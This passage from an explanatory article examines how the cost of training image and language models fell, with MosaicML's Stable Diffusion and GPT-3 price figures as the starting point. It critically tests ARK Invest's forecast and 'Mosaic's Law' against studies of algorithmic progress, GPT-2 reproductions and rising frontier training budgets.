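Patel and colleagues called the $47,700 model comparable to Stable Diffusion 2, but their account of the method includes no test scores to support this. The identical loss curves are good evidence that the lower precision did no harm, and averaging over fewer steps changes the final weights only slightly. So there is little reason to expect the faster recipe made the pictures worse.

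Gokaslan and colleagues tested the recipe more thoroughly, although with different training data. They first trained models with the Stable Diffusion 2 design on random subsets of LAION's collection of web pictures. They scored the models by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs; lower is better. Models trained on 10 million or 90 million pictures scored about as well as one trained on 1.1 billion, and quality dropped sharply only at 1 million. Needing fewer pictures makes the data much easier to collect, but it doesn't by itself make training cheaper, because GPU time depends on how many pictures the model processes, counting repeats.

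They then trained new models on openly licensed photographs with machine-written captions, and showed people pairs of pictures made from the same prompt. People preferred the small models, which have the same design as Stable Diffusion 2, to the public Stable Diffusion 2 only 37% and 38% of the time. The paper describes this as slightly less preferred, which understates the gap, because people chose the older model about five times for every three times they chose the new one. A version with the 2.6-billion-parameter U-Net of a later Stable Diffusion model showed no statistically significant difference. Since both the photographs and the captions were different, the 37% can't be attributed to the fast recipe. Still, the best human comparison available doesn't show that a model of the original size was equally good.

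Salesforce provides some outside support for the price range. It trained XGen-Image-1, a model with 860 million parameters, for about $75,000 on Google's AI chips, without MosaicML's platform. Salesforce reported that the model followed prompts as well as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1.

### Cheaper image models since 2023

In May 2024 the software company Anyscale announced that it had trained Stable Diffusion 2 for under $40,000. Xiao and Chen's figure of 13,165 A100-hours matches the result of dividing the same 2.87 billion pictures by the speeds they measured on 32 GPUs, so it excludes restarts, evaluation and the cost of encoding the pictures in advance. MosaicML's equivalent estimate for 32 GPUs was about 15,400 hours, so Anyscale used around 15% fewer, on A100s with twice the memory. The contract affected the dollar figure even more, since Anyscale's 13,165 hours cost $39,511 at Amazon's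 price for a one-year reservation and $67,405 on demand.

Changing the model and how it was trained saved much more. Sehwag and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, trained a 1.16-billion-parameter model for $1,890, using eight H100s for 2.6 days at $30 an hour for the whole machine. They replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the design used in language models, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. More patches require more computation, so they hid 75% of them during most of the training. A small additional network first mixed information between all the patches, so the visible quarter still carried some information about the hidden ones.

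Hiding patches probably explains only part of the low price. In a smaller experiment with the same amount of computation, hiding 75% of the patches gave an FID of 6.96, barely better than the 7.09 of a smaller network trained on every patch. Much of the saving came from a short training run on only 37 million pictures. Sehwag and colleagues compared the resulting model with earlier ones on FID and on GenEval, a test of whether a picture contains the objects, numbers, colours and positions in the prompt, where higher scores are better.

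| Model | A100-hours | FID | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 150,000 | 11.18 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 200,000 | 9.12 | 0.50 |
| PixArt-α (2023) | about 18,000 | 7.32 | 0.48 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | about 1,270 (equivalent) | 12.66 | 0.46 |

The $1,890 model scores between the two Stable Diffusion versions on GenEval and worse than both on FID. It also fails to draw even simple words. Its price excludes encoding the images and captions, which made up 18% of the estimated cost at MosaicML. Other image generators produced 15 million of its training images, so it benefited from models that cost far more to train.

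Adding those synthetic pictures to the training data left FID and GenEval scores almost unchanged. But when Sehwag and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose between pictures for a standard set of prompts, it preferred the model trained with the synthetic pictures 63% of the time and the one trained without them 21% of the time. Two models with equal scores can therefore produce pictures that look quite different to a viewer, so a claim of equal quality at a lower price is weaker if it relies on these scores alone.

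By 2026, small companies and individuals were training image models for similar sums or less. Photoroom's *PRX Part 3* (2026) describes a 24-hour run on 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs that cost about $1,500, or roughly $2 per GPU-hour. Photoroom's *PRX Pixel* gives a similar figure for a working version of the company's model that generates raw pixels and so needs no ready-made image encoder.

The cheapest documented general-purpose model of that year is probably HobbyLM-Image. In *HobbyLM*, Ganesan (2026) put its main training at about $300 of GPU time, or $445 with all the experiments. The model has 333 million parameters, well under half as many as Stable Diffusion's U-Net, and depends heavily on ready-made parts. One of these, the image encoder, shrinks a picture 32-fold in each direction, while Stable Diffusion's shrinks it eightfold. A 1,024-pixel picture therefore becomes a 32 by 32 grid, the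 size Stable Diffusion uses for a 256-pixel picture. Narrowing the subject lowers the cost further. *MiniDog* (2026), a teaching project, takes about an hour on four gaming GPUs to train a model that draws only dogs.

Strong image models remained expensive. *SeFi-Image* (2026) reports training a model that competes with the best open ones in 125,000 GPU-hours on A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. It presents this as a modest budget because a rival, Z-Image, took 314,000 hours on the faster H800. At $2 per GPU-hour, those runs would cost about $250,000 and $630,000. The second figure is slightly more than Mostaque's for the original Stable Diffusion.

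## Do the figures show a steady fall in training costs?

The investment firm ARK Invest based a forecast of training costs on MosaicML's $450,000 figure. Its *Big Ideas Monday Mini* (2023), a podcast episode on the firm's annual research report, put the cost of training a language model to GPT-3's level at $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. ARK called this a decline of 70% a year and expected it to continue through 2030. Training to a fixed standard did become much cheaper, but these two figures don't reliably show how quickly, and much of the drop between them came from a correction that developers could make only once.

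ARK named only itself as the source. The two figures match an outside estimate for GPT-3 by the cloud company Lambda and a September 2022 projection by MosaicML, so neither is an amount that anyone paid. ARK was also an investor in MosaicML, which Fortune (2022) listed among the holdings of ARK's Venture Fund in November 2022. According to ARK Invest's *Investing In Artificial Intelligence* (2023), MosaicML was the fund's first investment, in September 2022, and the sale to Databricks brought a return of about five times.

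### Taking the tenfold drop apart

Chuan Li of Lambda calculated the $4.6 million figure in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, soon after OpenAI published GPT-3. Li divided the run's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP by an assumed speed of 28 trillion FLOP per second for a V100, the Nvidia data-centre GPU that preceded the A100. At that speed, the training would take one GPU 355 years, which Li priced at $1.50 an hour.

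Li guessed the V100's speed at 16-bit precision by doubling its theoretical speed at 32 bits. Li noted in a footnote that the chip's Tensor Cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices, could in theory reach 112 trillion operations per second, but didn't expect real training to come close. The estimate therefore amounts to 25% utilization. At the 43% implied by MosaicML's price, training GPT-3 on the same V100s would have cost about $2.7 million.

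The drop from $4.6 million to $450,000 is roughly tenfold. GPT-3 took 2.9 times as much computation as MosaicML's plan, and MosaicML's customers would get 3.6 times as much computation for each dollar. Renting an A100 cost about $2 an hour, a third more than Lambda's price for a V100, but the A100s ran 4.8 times as fast as Li's V100s. Higher peak speed accounts for a factor of 2.8 and higher utilization for a factor of 1.7.

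The saving in computation came from raising the ratio of training tokens to parameters from GPT-3's 1.7 to about 20. That ratio is close to the one that needs the least computation, so changing it again would save almost nothing. Extending a trend line through ARK's two points means assuming that developers will find and correct an equally large inefficiency every couple of years.

The end point was probably also too low, because matching GPT-3 seems to take more training text than MosaicML had planned. The starting point is uncertain too. Forbes, in a passage quoted on steve.blog (2021), put the cost of training GPT-3 at nearly $12 million. The yearly rate of decline depends heavily on which figures one picks.

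| Cost in mid-2020 | Later cost | Years between | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.6 million (Lambda) | $450,000, MosaicML's projection | 2, as ARK counted | 69% |
| $4.6 million (Lambda) | $450,000, MosaicML's projection | 2.3, counted in months | 64% |
| $12 million (Forbes) | $450,000, MosaicML's projection | 2.3 | 76% |
| $4.6 million (Lambda) | $820,000, with enough text to match GPT-3 | 2.3 | 53% |
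| $4.6 million (Lambda) | $700,000–$900,000, MPT-30B | 3 | 42–47% |

Only the last row ends with a model that someone trained. Small differences in the yearly rate also compound into large differences in cost over the eight years of ARK's forecast. A cost of $450,000 in 2022 falls to about $30 in 2030 at 70% a year, but to about $1,070 at 53% a year.

### Mosaic's Law

In October 2021, before MosaicML published any of these prices, one of its investors predicted an even faster fall. Under "Mosaic's Law", learning per dollar would quadruple every year for the near future (steve.blog, 2021). The investor, who had also backed Rao's previous company, cited a fourfold improvement in the price-performance of training, which MosaicML had achieved by combining methods from universities and industry. The law was closer to a target than a trend, because it was based on one improvement and "learning"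 had no defined unit.

In June 2023, Chase and Effron quoted Rao as wanting to bring the cost of models down to "the 10's of thousands range", where many more customers could afford them. They added that another tenfold drop within a year would cut the cost of a language model from $200,000 to $20,000.

By April 2025 Rao was saying that the fourfold rate had already happened. *Databricks VP of AI* (Buntz, 2025) reports that he told a conference "we observed" costs falling fourfold each year since 2021. On that basis, Rao said, a $100 million project might cost $25 million a year later and perhaps $6 million a year after that.

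Rao compared this "400%" improvement with about 40% a year under Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and called it ten times faster. That exaggerates the gap, because quadrupling every year means doubling every six months, while growing 40% a year means doubling about every two years. Rao's rate is therefore about four times as fast.

MosaicML's image models fit the law that training costs fall fourfold a year, but its language models did not. The GPU-hours needed to train a Stable Diffusion model fell sixfold in about nine months. For a language model of GPT-3 quality, a fourfold yearly fall from $450,000 would have brought the cost to about $160,000 by June 2023, but MPT-30B cost over four times that. Image costs probably fell faster because the early image-training code was inefficient. MosaicML's language-model code already ran at over 40% of peak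 speed in 2022, so even perfect software could have made it only a little more than twice as fast.

### What studies of many models found

Researchers who compare large numbers of models get average rates not far from Rao's, but with very wide error ranges. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to anything from a 64-fold to a 1.5-fold fall each year.

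That estimate covers better methods, not cheaper computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Together, the two central estimates imply that cost falls 3.7-fold, or 73%, a year. ARK's 70% is therefore close to a reasonable central estimate, although the two figures behind it could not establish it.

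Rental prices give a similar rate for hardware. MosaicML charged about $2 for an A100-hour in 2022, and in 2026 Photoroom paid about the same for an H200, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100 and more memory. MosaicML had measured the H100 as 2.44 times as fast as the A100, so on average a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computation each year as the year before. The H100's rental price also fell, from the $5 an hour MosaicML listed in June 2023 to the $3.75 Sehwag and colleagues used in 2024.

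Efficiency has not improved at the same speed in every field. For programs that recognize objects in photographs, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a 97.7% reduction over seven years in the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. That is a fall of about 1.7-fold a year.

A newer estimate for language models is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. To separate progress due to better methods from progress due to larger runs, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, the models differ in size but share a training recipe, so the differences in their scores show how much capability extra computation adds.

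On average, multiplying the computation by e (about 2.72) raised capability by 0.168 points. Among the best models of each period, capability rose by another 0.297 points a year beyond what more computation would account for. Achieving that gain without better methods would have required e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much computation. So the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

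The answer depends heavily on which Llama generation one uses. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly fall and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one, and the full range is from 1 to 50 times a year. The method also assumes that progress is equally fast for small and large runs, which the researchers did not have enough data to test.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence against that assumption. The researchers trained small language models, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation each model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

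The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the run, from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, including a 352-fold gain they attributed to the move from the LSTM to early transformers and a 3.7-fold gain they attributed to rebalancing parameters and text. These are long extrapolations, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

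Their results matter for the price of GPT-3 quality because GPT-3 was already a transformer. Dividing 3,360 by 352, the gain from switching to transformers, leaves a factor of about 9.5 for everything else they counted, including a factor of 3.7 from the one-off rebalancing. They left out better tokenizers and better choice of training text, which could add up to another factor of five, because the available estimates were too uncertain. Still, a rate averaged over 2012 to 2023 includes the switch to transformers, the largest single gain of the period, which could not make GPT-3 any cheaper. If large gains mostly appear in large runs, progress should also slow as the run needed for a fixed level of quality gets smaller.

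### GPT-3 quality in 2026

GPT-3 quality would cost about $3,600 in 2026 at ARK's rate and about $1,800 at Rao's. At $2 an hour, $3,600 buys 1,800 hours on an H100. With MosaicML's measured speed-up and the utilization it planned for in 2022, those hours provide about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 1/150 of the compute used to train GPT-3. Training MPT-7B, a much smaller model, took about 19 times as much compute as $3,600 would buy.

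No training run documented in 2025 or 2026 appears to have matched GPT-3's test scores for close to $3,600. This is limited evidence against the forecast, because few developers have a reason to stop at the level of a 2020 model. Those who train small models usually use much more text per parameter than would minimize the training cost, so that the model is cheaper to run later.

There have been more attempts to reproduce GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. It had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3, and Stanford HAI estimates that it cost $50,000 to train. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, reproduced it in 24 hours on eight H100s for $672. In January 2026 a model trained with nanochat, his teaching project, beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests after three hours of training on the same kind of machine, for about $73.

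A fall from $50,000 to $73 in seven years averages about 2.5-fold, or 60%, a year. Karpathy's runs are unusually good evidence because he published the code and the hardware is easy to rent. However, the $50,000 is an estimate, and GPT-2's performance is easy to match. The $73 works out at about $3 per H100-hour, so at $2 the same run would have cost under $50.

If the cost of GPT-3 quality had fallen at the same rate, the $450,000 of 2022 would be about $11,500 in 2026. Starting instead from MPT-30B's mid-2023 price gives $45,000 to $58,000. The true figure could be lower, since the gains may be greater for a model of GPT-3's size. Both estimates are in Rao's "10's of thousands", though a few years later than Chase and Effron had imagined, and well above ARK's $3,600.

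### Why spending rose

The cost of training a model to a fixed standard fell, but the most advanced models became more expensive to train. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, published on 31 January 2023, the same day as ARK's *Big Ideas 2023*, reported the opposite trend to ARK's. Across 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, the cost of the final training run had grown about threefold a year.

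Both trends can be right because they measure different things. ARK estimated the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 again, while Epoch AI estimated what developers were paying to train each year's new models. Epoch AI's later study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, covers 45 models that were each among the ten largest by training computation when they came out. Their training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The study's dollar figures cover electricity and the share of the hardware's value used up in training, so they are not directly comparable with MosaicML's rental prices.

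Google's PaLM cost an estimated $8 million to train in 2022, according to Stanford HAI, 160 times as much as GPT-2 three years earlier. In *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, Meyer (2024) put GPT-4's cost at more than $100 million and described expectations of models costing $1 billion.

Lower costs probably encouraged this spending. A developer competing to have the best model gains little from reproducing last year's for less money, so it puts the savings into a larger run. If budgets grow 2.4-fold a year and each dollar buys 3.7 times as much training as the year before, the largest runs become almost nine times as powerful every year. Price cuts like those MosaicML advertised therefore mattered most to customers who needed a good model of their own but didn't need it to match the leaders' models.
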